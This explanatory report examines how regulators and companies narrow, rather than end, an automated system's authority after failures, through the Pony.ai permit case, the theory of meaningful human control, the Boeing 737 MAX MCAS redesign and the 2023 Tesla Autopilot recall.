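# Narrowing automated authority after a failure instead of ending it

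## What it means to narrow a system's authority, and how to judge the result

When an automated system causes harm, the company that runs it or the regulator that licenses it must decide what the system may do next. Termination ends the automated function, by removal, withdrawal of permission or permanent shutdown. Suspension stops it temporarily. Repair is meant to make the system act correctly without reducing what it may do. Partial rollback, or narrowing, keeps the system in use with less automated authority. Automated authority is what a system may do without a person deciding first, including how far, how often and where it may act.

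One crash in California drew most of these responses in turn. In October 2021 a test car belonging to Pony.ai, a self-driving car company, hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing paper for a legislative hearing, says the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) swiftly revoked the company's permit. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, found that the software could treat a trivial rounding discrepancy as an error in the car's location. The driving system had switched itself off, and the car crashed within 2.5 seconds. Pony.ai corrected the code, and NHTSA judged the repair sufficient. The DMV gave the permit back by late 2022 but still required a safety driver, a person in the car who can take over.

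A safety driver might not have prevented the 2021 crash, because that person would have had at most two and a half seconds to notice that the car had stopped driving itself and to correct its course. Requiring a safety driver may have made the cars safer in other situations, or it may have served mainly to make them acceptable again. Many decisions to narrow a system's authority raise the same doubt, and resolving it requires defining some terms.

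### The kinds of narrowing

Adding a second sensor narrows a system's authority if the system must stop acting when the two sensors disagree. If it can instead choose the better reading and continue, the change is only a repair. Boeing's revised software for the 737 MAX airliner has less authority than before because it compares two sensors and stays inactive when they disagree.

Limits on activation or magnitude cap how often or how strongly a system may act. For example, an insulin pump with a maximum hourly dose still controls when it delivers insulin, but a software error cannot make it exceed that maximum, provided that the cap works independently of the faulty software.

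A regulator can limit where and when a driving system operates by shrinking its operational design domain, the engineering term for the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the system is meant to operate. Under California's 2018 rules, the DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. Rules adopted in April 2026 allow it to reduce the number of cars a company runs in an area, to restrict the area, road types, weather or hours in which they run, or to require a person in the vehicle. Local emergency officials can also close off an area for the length of an incident. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must then direct their cars out of the area within two minutes.

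Human confirmation means the system proposes an action and a person approves it. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) recommends a graduated version for AI systems that can use software tools. Low-risk actions may go ahead automatically. Medium-risk actions need explicit confirmation from a person who can see the evidence, and high-risk actions need verification through an independent channel.

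Monitoring the person who supervises a machine, with cameras, sensors or warnings, leaves the machine's powers largely unchanged. Tesla used this approach in its 2023 recall of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. Such monitoring reduces automated authority only to the extent that the system stops working when the person stops paying attention.

These measures differ most in how much they depend on people paying attention. A hard limit, such as barring a self-driving car from a type of road, holds whether or not anyone is paying attention. A supervision requirement, such as a safety driver, works only if a person watches, checks or approves. For example, a stair gate keeps a toddler off the stairs even when the parent is tired or in another room, while a rule that a parent must watch the toddler works only while the parent is watching. Hard limits have their own weaknesses, since somebody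 can leave the gate open, and a gate on the stairs doesn't protect the toddler from the stove.

### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where many governments and scholars endorsed it before anyone had defined it in detail. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) supplied a definition based on a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Their theory holds that people are responsible for an action when the mechanism that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the mechanism through which people act, and from this they derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

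Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons or facts changed. One example of how this can fail is an image classifier that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It was right every time, but only because most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A good record is therefore weak evidence of tracking. A system can run for a year without an accident because the feature it relied on always occurred together with the feature that mattered during that year.

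The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of designers or legislators as well as those of the operator, so a car that obeys the traffic laws against the wishes of an impatient driver can still satisfy it. The condition can be met either by making the machine more responsive or by changing its surroundings so that the hard situations do not arise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car unable to deal safely with pedestrians and cyclists might remain under meaningful human control if it had separate lanes. This is the best philosophical support for limiting where a system may operate, because such limits can bring the system under control without making it more capable.

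Tracing requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to meet two tests. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have, and must also be in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it. Responsibility for a drunk-driving crash, for example, traces back to the decision to drink before driving, even if the driver was incapable of driving carefully by the time of the crash. With complex systems, there may be nobody who meets both tests. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

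On this account, putting a person in the loop does little to ensure meaningful human control. Someone whose task is to press a button when a light comes on may have neither the information nor the options to influence what happens. Meaningful control also doesn't guarantee good conduct. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable. Both conditions for meaningful control are matters of degree and depend on context, so people who agree on the definition can still disagree about a particular machine. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* examines cars that switch between human and automated driving, including those with Tesla's Autopilot, to bring the tracking condition closer to something engineers could design for.

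### Legitimacy, deserved and undeserved

People also need to accept that a system should stay in use after a failure. Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) defines legitimacy as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an entity's actions are "desirable, proper, or appropriate" by the norms, values and beliefs of some social system. For an automated system, the relevant audiences are the public, the courts and regulators. Suchman distinguished legitimacy based on an audience's own interests, on its moral approval, and on its understanding the entity and taking it for granted.

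Legitimacy is a perception, and perceptions can be accurate. If a regulator examines a modified aircraft closely, in a way that could have ended in refusal, and then lets it fly, passengers have good grounds for accepting the decision. A company can reasonably want that result. But people may also accept an aircraft without such an examination. *Organizational Legitimacy* (Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, 2016), a later review that Suchman co-wrote, distinguishes organisations that are "accepted", because nobody has questioned them lately, from those that are "proper", because somebody has assessed them. According to a footnote, regulators may give some prominent organisations only pro forma scrutiny, in which case their approval is closer to habit than to judgement.

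Deephouse and colleagues also regard open dispute over an organisation's legitimacy as unstable, with opinion tending to settle one way or the other. A failure can start such a dispute about a system, and a visible concession can help to settle it in the system's favour whether or not the concession works. An older idea that Deephouse and colleagues cite, from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan, suggests how. When an organisation adopts features that society already regards as correct, those features protect its conduct from questioning. Human review is such a feature. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, has argued that rules requiring human oversight can lend legitimacy to flawed government algorithms in this way.

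### The person who has to watch

A known weakness of supervision requirements is automation complacency, the decline in human checking when an automated system usually works. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants but also covers flight decks. Studies of vigilance had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Bainbridge added that operators will not monitor a control system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long period. Human checking is therefore worth less as the machine becomes more reliable. Requiring the operator to do something helps only to a limited extent. Plants had long required operators to keep a written log, but people could write down numbers without noticing what they were.

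Manual skills also fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a novice in an emergency. Knowledge of the plant's current state takes time to build. Bainbridge observed that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before taking over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. A monitor who must step in suddenly has no time to do this, and by then something unusual has already gone wrong.

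Even a perfectly alert supervisor would face a further problem. Operators often install a computer because it decides faster than a person can and takes more into account. In those cases the supervisor cannot check in real time that it is following its rules correctly, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The paper explains why nobody should presume that a supervision requirement works, but it draws on earlier studies and reports no new experiment, so it does not measure how large these effects are in a car or an office.

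When such a requirement fails, the supervisor often takes the blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who absorbs the blame for an accident despite having had limited control over the system, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the tubes that measured airspeed, and the autopilot handed control to the pilots in a mode without the usual protection against stalling. One pilot pulled the nose up, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it. The plane's angle then became so extreme that the computer classed the readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the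 readings became valid again and the warning returned. The plane hit the water four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze. American news stories concentrated on the pilots' confusion and mentioned further down that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the tubes, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish acknowledges that the pilots made errors but argues that they received a disproportionate share of the blame. The argument concerns blame in the press and in official reports more than liability in court. Elish also sets out its limits. After the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, blame fell on the manufacturer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and the public heard of it only after months of inquiry. A moral crumple zone forms more easily when the public learns of an accident immediately and someone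 was at the controls. Adding a supervisor to a system that has just failed creates the second of these conditions.

### Four questions to put to any narrowing

These ideas reduce to four practical questions.

1. Does the limit hold without anyone's attention? If it does, complacency cannot wear it away, and what remains to check is whether it covers the right danger.

2. Does the person have the time, information and means to change the outcome? Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement. The shortage may be of time, expertise, evidence or authority, and a generous supply of one does not make up for the absence of another.

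3. Who can undo the limit? Under California's new rules a manufacturer may ask the DMV to lift a restriction, and must submit data describing how it has dealt with the deficiency. A limit that the operator can switch off alone offers less. For AI systems, Kasneci and Kasneci want permission enforced outside the model, so that the software proposing an action has no power to authorise it.

4. Did anyone measure the effect afterwards? Kasneci and Kasneci propose planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, along with recording the time spent on each case and how often reviewers overrule the system. They point out that a very high approval rate could mean an excellent system or a ceremonial review. Planted errors can help to tell those apart. Theirs is a perspective paper with no trial behind it, but the measurements are ordinary ones that most organisations could make.

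### The case for ending the function, and the case for narrowing it

Narrowing a system's authority cannot answer every objection to automation. In the weapons debate, the Holy See and others have argued that no machine should control whether a human being lives or dies, however advanced it becomes. Capping the number of targets would not meet that objection. Bainbridge reached a similar conclusion about certain industrial processes, but on practical grounds. When a failure unfolds within seconds and without warning, no operator can respond, so the process needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, "the process should not be built".

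There is also an institutional argument for termination. Restrictions tend to be temporary, and the company that wants one lifted usually holds most of the data on whether lifting it would be safe. Supervisors grow less watchful as the memory of the accident fades, and the system's return to service removes much of the pressure to find out what went wrong. It is at least easy to verify that a function has been terminated.

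One argument for narrowing an automated system's authority instead of ending it is that the task usually remains. Somebody still has to fly the plane or drive the passenger, and people fail too. Elish, though critical, accepts that highly automated systems have made air travel significantly safer overall. If Bainbridge is right about fading skills, people who take a task back after years of automation may also do it worse than their predecessors did. A regulator with only severe penalties may hesitate to use any. The California DMV acted against only two manufacturers before its new rules, though a scarcity of serious failures could partly explain that. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven share many of the critics' worries about autonomous weapons, but they allow that a highly autonomous system could remain under meaningful human control if technology and institutions improved and its users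 limited it to the right kind of operation.

Whether narrowing a system's authority works depends largely on whether anyone knows why the system failed. If the cause lies in particular roads, speeds or sensor readings, a hard limit can keep the system out of those conditions and let it carry on with the rest of its work. If the cause is unknown, a limit based on the circumstances of the last accident may do nothing to prevent another. This would have been the case with the image classifier that identified wolves by the snow behind them, until someone noticed the snow.

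## Boeing 737 MAX: a second sensor and a cap on what the software could do

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019. Investigators found that on both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down repeatedly because one sensor gave a false reading. After the first crash, the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), left the software unchanged and told pilots how to counter it. After the second crash, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months, then let it return to service with much less authority for MCAS.

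### What MCAS was for

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, the 737 NG, and they sit higher and further forward. The FAA (2020) explains that this changes how the aircraft handles at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the direction the nose points and the oncoming air. Near a stall or in a very tight turn, the control column feels lighter than the regulations allow. A heavier column makes it harder for the pilot to stall the aircraft by accident.

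Boeing chose to meet the rule with software called MCAS. A pilot controls a 737's pitch mainly with the column, which moves the elevators, two hinged surfaces at the back of the tail. The whole horizontal tail, called the stabiliser, also tilts. Pilots trim it, or adjust its angle, with switches on the control wheel so that they don't have to keep pushing or pulling the column. At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabiliser in the nose-down direction, by up to 2.5 degrees at low speed, so the pilot had to pull harder. It worked only in manual flight with the wing flaps up. Airliners seldom reach such angles, and according to Boeing's *737 Updates*, most crews will probably never meet the conditions that activate the current version.

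### How one false reading became a dive

The aircraft carries two angle-of-attack sensors, one small vane on each side of the nose, but the original MCAS used only one on any flight. Two flight control computers alternated from flight to flight, and each used the vane on its own side.

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar fitted a second-hand sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. A Florida workshop had miscalibrated the sensor while repairing it. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, says the left and right sensors' readings differed by about 21 degrees throughout the next two flights. The second of these was Flight 610, which crashed.

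Once the pilots had raised the flaps, the false reading was above the threshold for MCAS, so the software tilted the stabiliser nose-down. It based the size of the movement on the airspeed and the false angle of attack, regardless of how far the stabiliser had already moved. The pilots pressed their trim switches to bring the nose back up, which stopped MCAS but also reset it. Five seconds after they let go, the reading was still high, so MCAS tilted the stabiliser again and the cycle repeated. Boeing had assumed that crews would use the switches to undo each movement completely. If they undid only part of it, the next movement began with the stabiliser already tilted further nose-down than before.

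Pulling back on the column didn't stop MCAS either, even though it clearly showed that the pilot wanted the nose up. On other 737s, pulling back cuts off any nose-down movement of the stabiliser. MCAS had to move the stabiliser against the pilot's pull to work, so Boeing disabled that cut-off whenever MCAS was active.

The recorder on Flight 610 logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots in the last seven minutes. For most of that time, the captain's inputs kept the trim above 5 units, where one unit is one degree. The captain then handed control to the first officer. An eight-second activation lowered the trim from 5.4 units to 3.4, and the first officer's correction raised it only to 3.6. More activations followed. The pull on the column reached 103 pounds but did not stop the descent, and the recording ends about a minute after the handover.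 All 189 people on board died.

Boeing had not foreseen this sequence because it had underrated the hazard of a false activation. According to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*, the lower rating meant that Boeing never tested the full 2.5-degree movement in a simulator or considered repeated false activations. Boeing had also assumed, following FAA guidance, that pilots would respond within three seconds.

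### The first response: a procedure for the crew

Another crew had survived the same fault in the same aircraft the evening before. Flying from Denpasar to Jakarta, they cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches, then trimmed with a hand-turned wheel for most of the way. A third pilot riding in the cockpit helped by warning them that the aircraft was diving.

Little of this reached the people who had to repair the aircraft. According to KNKT, the captain's log entry left out the stall warning, the stabiliser trouble and the use of the switches, and the engineer in Jakarta treated the fault as a problem with the altitude and airspeed readings. A message telling the crew that the two vanes disagreed would probably have led to the real cause, but it didn't work on this aircraft because the display software had mistakenly tied it to an optional indicator that only about 20% of airlines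 had chosen. Boeing had found the mistake in 2017, judged that it didn't affect safety, and scheduled a correction for 2020.

The FAA took the earlier crew's success as evidence that an average crew with no prior warning could handle the problem. On 7 November 2018 it issued an emergency directive requiring pilots to follow a revised version of the existing checklist for a runaway stabiliser. The agency called this an interim measure and told Boeing to work on the software. Meanwhile, MCAS kept all its authority, and the directive relied entirely on pilots to supervise it. The evidence that they could do so was thin. Only two crews were known to have faced the failure on this aircraft; one had died, and the other had had an extra person in the cockpit.

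The directive also left out useful information. In the Canadian House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities' *Evidence* (2020), the engineer Gilles Primeau says that putting the flaps down to any setting disables MCAS, and that the crew had five seconds after each command before the next. Primeau believed that the Ethiopian crew would have had a much better chance if they had known both facts. The Lion Air recording is consistent with the point about the flaps, since the long run of commands began when the crew raised them for the second time. The magazine Flying notes that other critics faulted Boeing and the FAA for not even naming MCAS in their advice to pilots after the first crash.

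About a month after the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that leaving the software unchanged would lead to at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft, according to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019). AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that the agency also concluded that 99 crews out of 100 could comply with the directive and react successfully within 10 seconds. If both figures belong to one calculation, they imply that crews would have to rescue the aircraft about 1,500 times. If 1 crew in 10 failed instead of 1 in 100, there would be about 150 crashes.

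There was little evidence for the figure of 99 in 100, and the case for waiting depended on it. Waiting seemed defensible because most of those 15 crashes were expected many years later, when thousands of the aircraft would be flying, and the FAA meant to require new software long before then. A later review by the National Academy of Sciences criticised the FAA's method of risk assessment more generally. Flying's *Report Finds Gaps in FAA Risk Assessment After 737 Max Problems* lists insufficient training and expertise among the method's weaknesses. The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA’s faulty 737 MAX risk assessment* describes results that looked very precise but were based on subjective judgements instead of data. The public learned of the estimate only when a House committee released it in December 2019, as FlightGlobal reported.

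The second crash came on 10 March 2019, four months after the directive, when a false reading from the left vane set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302. SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* records four successive activations in the six-minute flight, with the engines still at take-off thrust. The crew cut power to the stabiliser's motor, as the directive prescribed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel against the force of the air. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. All 157 people on board died. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March, after satellite tracking data and wreckage had linked the two accidents.

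### The redesign

The FAA abandoned the assumption behind the directive when it set out the changes it required of Boeing. After any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight had to be "not dependent on the timeliness of the flightcrew performing a non-normal procedure". A crew that was slow to find or carry out the right checklist still had to be able to fly safely. This requirement shaped most of the new design, which the FAA describes item by item.

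Each flight control computer now receives the readings from both vanes. If the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the software disables MCAS and a related function called speed trim for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light. The crew does not need to take any action. Boeing chose 5.5 degrees to allow for sensor tolerances and ordinary differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage. The difference on Flight 610 was almost four times that threshold.

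If a vane's electrical circuit fails in a way that the electronics can detect, however, the computer discards that vane's reading and MCAS keeps operating with the other vane. The redesigned aircraft can therefore still fly with MCAS relying on a single sensor. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely improbable and the other limits would still restrict what MCAS could do.

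MCAS can now activate only once for each high-angle event. The reading has to rise from low to high after the flaps are up, so a vane that is already stuck high cannot trigger it. Pressing the trim switches pauses the command but no longer resets it. MCAS's total nose-down movement cannot exceed 2.5 degrees until the measured angle has fallen again. This prevents the cycle of resets and reactivations that produced 26 commands on Flight 610.

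The software also caps the stabiliser's total movement. It compares the stabiliser's current position with its position when MCAS first acted, and if the difference reaches a set limit, MCAS and speed trim shut down for the rest of the flight. At that limit, the pilots can still hold the aircraft level with the column alone, without touching the trim switches or cutting the power to the motor. Given the other changes, the FAA does not expect the cap ever to be reached. It is still valuable because it would contain repeated false commands whatever their cause, while comparing the vanes only deals with a bad vane.

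The cap cannot work if the computer enforcing it has failed. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020), an independent panel's report, records that simulator tests during certification had exposed a possible fault in the processor and memory. The broader safety review also found a computer failure that was extremely unlikely but would have needed prompt action from the pilots. Boeing responded by making each of the two computers check the other's stabiliser commands. If one computer's commands differ from the checking computer's own calculation for a total of one second, the checking computer takes over and blocks the other.

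Other changes depend on people. The message that the two sensors disagree now works on every aircraft, and appears when their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for 10 seconds. Boeing revised or added eight checklists, and US airline pilots had to complete special training, including a session in a full flight simulator, before flying the aircraft. Airlines had to test both sensors on each aircraft before it returned to service. The crew is now a backup to software limits that work without it, whereas the 2018 directive relied on the crew alone.

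The FAA made all the compliance decisions itself instead of delegating some to Boeing, and its staff spent more than 60,000 hours on the review. Only four airline crews took part in its trial, and each faced at least four of seven simulated faults. Four crews are too few to show that 99 in 100 would react correctly, but the redesign doesn't depend on such proof, which is its main advantage over the directive.

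### The arithmetic of a second sensor

A second sensor makes a false activation much less likely, but it also makes the aircraft more likely to lose the function. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that each sensor has a 1 in 100,000 chance of giving a falsely high reading on any flight, that the sensors fail independently, and that the fleet makes 10 million flights.

| Illustrative design | Expected false activations | Expected flights on which the function shuts down |
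|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 100 | None, because the software cannot detect the fault |
| Two sensors, compared | At most 0.001 | About 200 |
| Three sensors, majority vote | At most 0.003 | At most 0.003 |

With one sensor, any false reading can activate the system. With two, both must be wrong on the same flight and by similar amounts, or the comparison will catch the error. If each sensor independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being wrong on a flight, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in 10 billion. But a failure of either sensor now shuts the function down, so it is lost about 200 times in 10 million flights.

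When two sensors disagree, the software cannot tell which one is wrong, so it is safest for the function to stop. With three sensors, the software can ignore the one that disagrees with the other two and keep the function running. Both figures for three sensors are very small because at least two sensors would have to fail on the same flight.

When the vanes roughly agree, Boeing's software takes the middle of three numbers: the two current readings and the result of the previous calculation. This smooths out a reading that flickers up and down. It cannot settle a real disagreement between the vanes, as a vote among three sensors could, because the third number isn't an independent measurement.

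The figure in the table depends heavily on the assumption that the two vanes fail independently. If 1 failure in 1,000 affected both vanes in the same way, perhaps because one workshop had miscalibrated both, the 100 failures expected of a single vane would produce 0.1 false activations, 100 times the figure in the table. Extra sensors of the same type protect less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests if the same ice, birds or repair mistake can disable them together.

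The trade is a good one for MCAS because the aircraft can finish a flight without it. The FAA reports that the aircraft's basic stall behaviour met the rules in a series of stall tests, both with MCAS working and without it. Flight tests also confirmed that the aircraft could continue and land safely after MCAS and speed trim failed completely. Comparing two sensors would be a poor choice for a function that had to keep working throughout the flight.

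### The case for removing MCAS

On 19 November 2019, Jim Marko, a manager at Transport Canada, the Canadian regulator, emailed colleagues in the United States, Europe and Brazil to argue for removing MCAS if the aircraft could fly safely without it. He was troubled that new problems kept appearing in the revised software and wrote that "MCAS has to go". The Air Current, an aviation news site, published the email and the accompanying slides.

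Marko's main concern was complexity. MCAS had introduced dangerous behaviour that the 737 NG did not have, and engineers were now adding more software to suppress it. Marko doubted anyone could be sure they had caught everything that might go wrong. Without MCAS the aircraft would handle a little differently from its predecessor in some conditions, but Marko thought regulators could easily find a way to accept that. The slides also described the limit meant to let pilots counter MCAS with the control column alone as "ineffective" in the version then under review. Marko also feared that the final decision would not be made on technical grounds.

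CFJC Today's *Transport Canada official says software blamed for Boeing Max 8 crashes must* (2019) quotes Linh Le, a system safety engineer at the FAA, who had also questioned the need for MCAS from a safety standpoint. Transport Canada confirmed that Marko's email was genuine but said it had not systematically reviewed the views in it.

The main objection to removing MCAS was that the aircraft would then not comply with the rules. Lampert and Shepardson (2019), in *Canadian official's critique of 737 MAX software reflects 'working-level' view*, report that a regulatory official thought the 737 MAX was unlikely to meet the handling requirements without MCAS. An industry source told them that removal would carry only a "minor" risk but that the rules would not allow it. The FAA took the same position on compliance a year later. Boeing could remove MCAS only by replacing it with something comparable,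 and it had not proposed a replacement.

This reply is about whether the aircraft would be legal, but Marko was asking whether it would be safer. The stall tests give Marko some support, since the FAA accepts an aircraft without MCAS for the rest of any flight on which the vanes disagree. But the FAA can consistently accept an occasional loss of MCAS and still refuse its permanent removal. If Boeing removed MCAS, every pilot who came close to a stall would feel the lighter control column, whereas with MCAS installed a pilot feels it only if MCAS has already failed on that flight.

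The answer therefore depends on how dangerous MCAS still is. The original version could put an aircraft into a dive to correct a difference in feel that hardly any crew would ever encounter, so removing it was clearly better than relying on pilots to intervene. The redesigned version can still activate falsely, but the pilots should then be able to hold the nose up with the column. Marko's remaining argument is that the added software could contain an undiscovered fault. The processor problem found in the simulator shows that this worry was reasonable. However, Marko wrote the email a year before the FAA approved the final version, so it is better evidence about the state of the work in 2019 than about the aircraft that returned to service.

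### Objections to the return, and the record since

Marko wanted to end one function. Even the aircraft's critics in Congress, including Representative Peter DeFazio, who led the House investigation, had not called for a permanent grounding (Fortune, 2020). Michael Stumo, whose daughter died on the Ethiopian flight, asked the FAA to halt its approval process because of the investigation's findings. The FAA let the aircraft return to service on 18 November 2020.

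Six days later, relatives of other victims told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Transport, Infrastructure and Communities that they still considered the plane unsafe. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife, three children and mother-in-law on the Ethiopian flight, pointed out that if MCAS shuts down, pilots may still have to turn the manual trim wheel, and that the older warning system can confuse them with many alerts at once. Primeau's main objection, which was unrelated to MCAS, was that a single electric motor moves the 737's stabiliser, with the pilots' muscles as the backup, whereas comparable airliners have two or three motors. The FAA said it had flight-tested the force needed to turn the wheel and found manual trimming adequate even after the most critical failures it had identified.

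The Senate Commerce Committee's rule-by-rule analysis, *Original 737 Max Design Non-compliances with 14 CFR Part 25*, supports the objection about alerts. It concludes that better procedures and training took the place of design changes that would have met the latest standard for warning crews. The aircraft therefore still relies on supervision in one respect. The new limits stop MCAS from overpowering the pilots, but a crew with a faulty vane may still have to make sense of several warnings at once. The FAA's advisory panel judged the redesign compliant and safe but deferred some questions about warnings, including how prominent the airspeed-disagreement warning should be.

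The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) cleared the aircraft in January 2021 and asked for somewhat more than the FAA had. It explicitly allowed crews to stop a false stall warning, the kind that had shaken the captain's control column for most of Flight 610. It also temporarily barred the autopilot for certain high-precision landings, and Boeing agreed to make the aircraft more resistant to faulty angle-of-attack readings.

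In the first four years after the return to service, no 737 MAX crashed because of MCAS. Missing bolts caused the best-known accident of that period, in which a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024. The original MCAS fault had caused two crashes within two years of the aircraft's entry into service. Vanes still fail, and have more chances to as the fleet grows, so the record is good evidence that the redesign fixed that fault. It is weaker evidence about the rare software faults that worried Marko, because four years without one would be unsurprising whether or not the software still had them.

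In December 2022, Congress exempted two later models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, from a deadline for fitting a modern crew-alerting system, and in return required two additions across the MAX fleet. One is a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. The other is an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which calculates an additional angle-of-attack value from other instruments. This value can help show which of two disagreeing vanes is wrong, which the 2020 comparison cannot do. Airlines have three years from the FAA's certification of the MAX 10 to fit both additions to aircraft already in service.

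## The 2023 Tesla Autopilot recall: more monitoring of the driver

In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the controls on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, might not be enough to stop drivers from misusing it. The remedy, a software update sent over the internet, left nearly all of Autopilot's authority in place and added warnings, checks and penalties for the driver, whereas Boeing had cut back what MCAS could do. Within five months the regulator, NHTSA, was investigating whether the update had worked.

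### What Autopilot does and how it checks on the driver

Autopilot combines two features. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control holds a set speed and slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. Autosteer detects lane markings and nearby vehicles and keeps the car in its lane. Together they provide Level 2 driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a human driver supervises at all times. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) states that the driver remains the operator of the car and must keep their hands on the wheel, watch the road and step in when necessary.

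Full Self-Driving is a separate Tesla product that also drives on city streets and through junctions. Despite its name, it too is Level 2 and needs constant supervision. The two products have different records and have faced different investigations, although public discussion often treats them as one.

Autopilot has two ways of checking that the driver is supervising it. A sensor in the steering detects the slight turning force of a hand on the wheel, and newer cars also have a cabin camera that faces the driver. If the car detects too few signs of attention, it displays a message, then adds sounds, and eventually switches Autopilot off. Both checks measure attention only indirectly. A driver can rest a hand on the wheel while reading a phone, or look at the road while thinking about something else.

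### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA opened the investigation in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas on Autopilot and stationary emergency vehicles. In June 2022 it moved the case to a more detailed stage, an engineering analysis numbered EA22002. According to NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the summary that closed the case, staff reviewed 956 crashes reported through August 2023 and set aside 489. Most of those had too little data, were another vehicle's fault, or were unrelated to Autopilot. The 489 also included 75 crashes involving a test version of Full Self-Driving, according to a table in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

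The remaining 467 crashes were of three types. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. All 14 deaths that NHTSA counted among the 467 happened in these frontal crashes. In 145, the car lost its grip, usually on a wet road, and left its lane. In the other 111, the driver appears to have switched off Autosteer without realising it. Turning the wheel hard enough cancelled Autosteer but left the cruise control running, so the car kept its speed with nobody steering.

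For 109 of the frontal crashes, NHTSA had enough data to measure how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before the impact. The hazard was visible for at least ten seconds in 19 crashes, for five to ten seconds in 40, for two to five seconds in 42, and for less than two seconds in 8. A car travelling at 70 miles per hour covers about 155 metres in five seconds, and a driver who takes a second and a half to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 115 metres to stop. An attentive driver would therefore probably have had room to stop in more than half of these crashes, even without steering.

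Few drivers used the time they had to brake or steer. In the 135 incidents where NHTSA could reconstruct the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and 78% steered that late or not at all. These drivers crashed even though they had met Tesla's own criteria for attention at the time. Most of them had more time than a safety driver in the Pony.ai car would have had, as well as a working brake pedal and a clear view. But they weren't paying attention, so more monitoring was at least aimed at a real cause.

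More monitoring of the driver was a less obvious answer to the other two types of crash. Once a car starts to slide on a wet road, it leaves its lane almost immediately, and even an alert driver may be unable to hold it. The driver's best chance to prevent the crash is to avoid using Autopilot on that road. Drivers who had cancelled the automated steering by accident also had little time. Of the 55 such crashes that NHTSA examined in most detail, 43 happened less than five seconds after the override.

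NHTSA faulted Autopilot's design as well as the drivers. It found that Autopilot was an outlier among Level 2 systems because it combined weak checks on the driver with permissive operating capabilities. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. Other cars the agency tested allowed the adjustment and then resumed lane-keeping by themselves. The agency also objected to the name "Autopilot" because it suggested that the driver was not in control, whereas competitors used words such as "assist" or "team".

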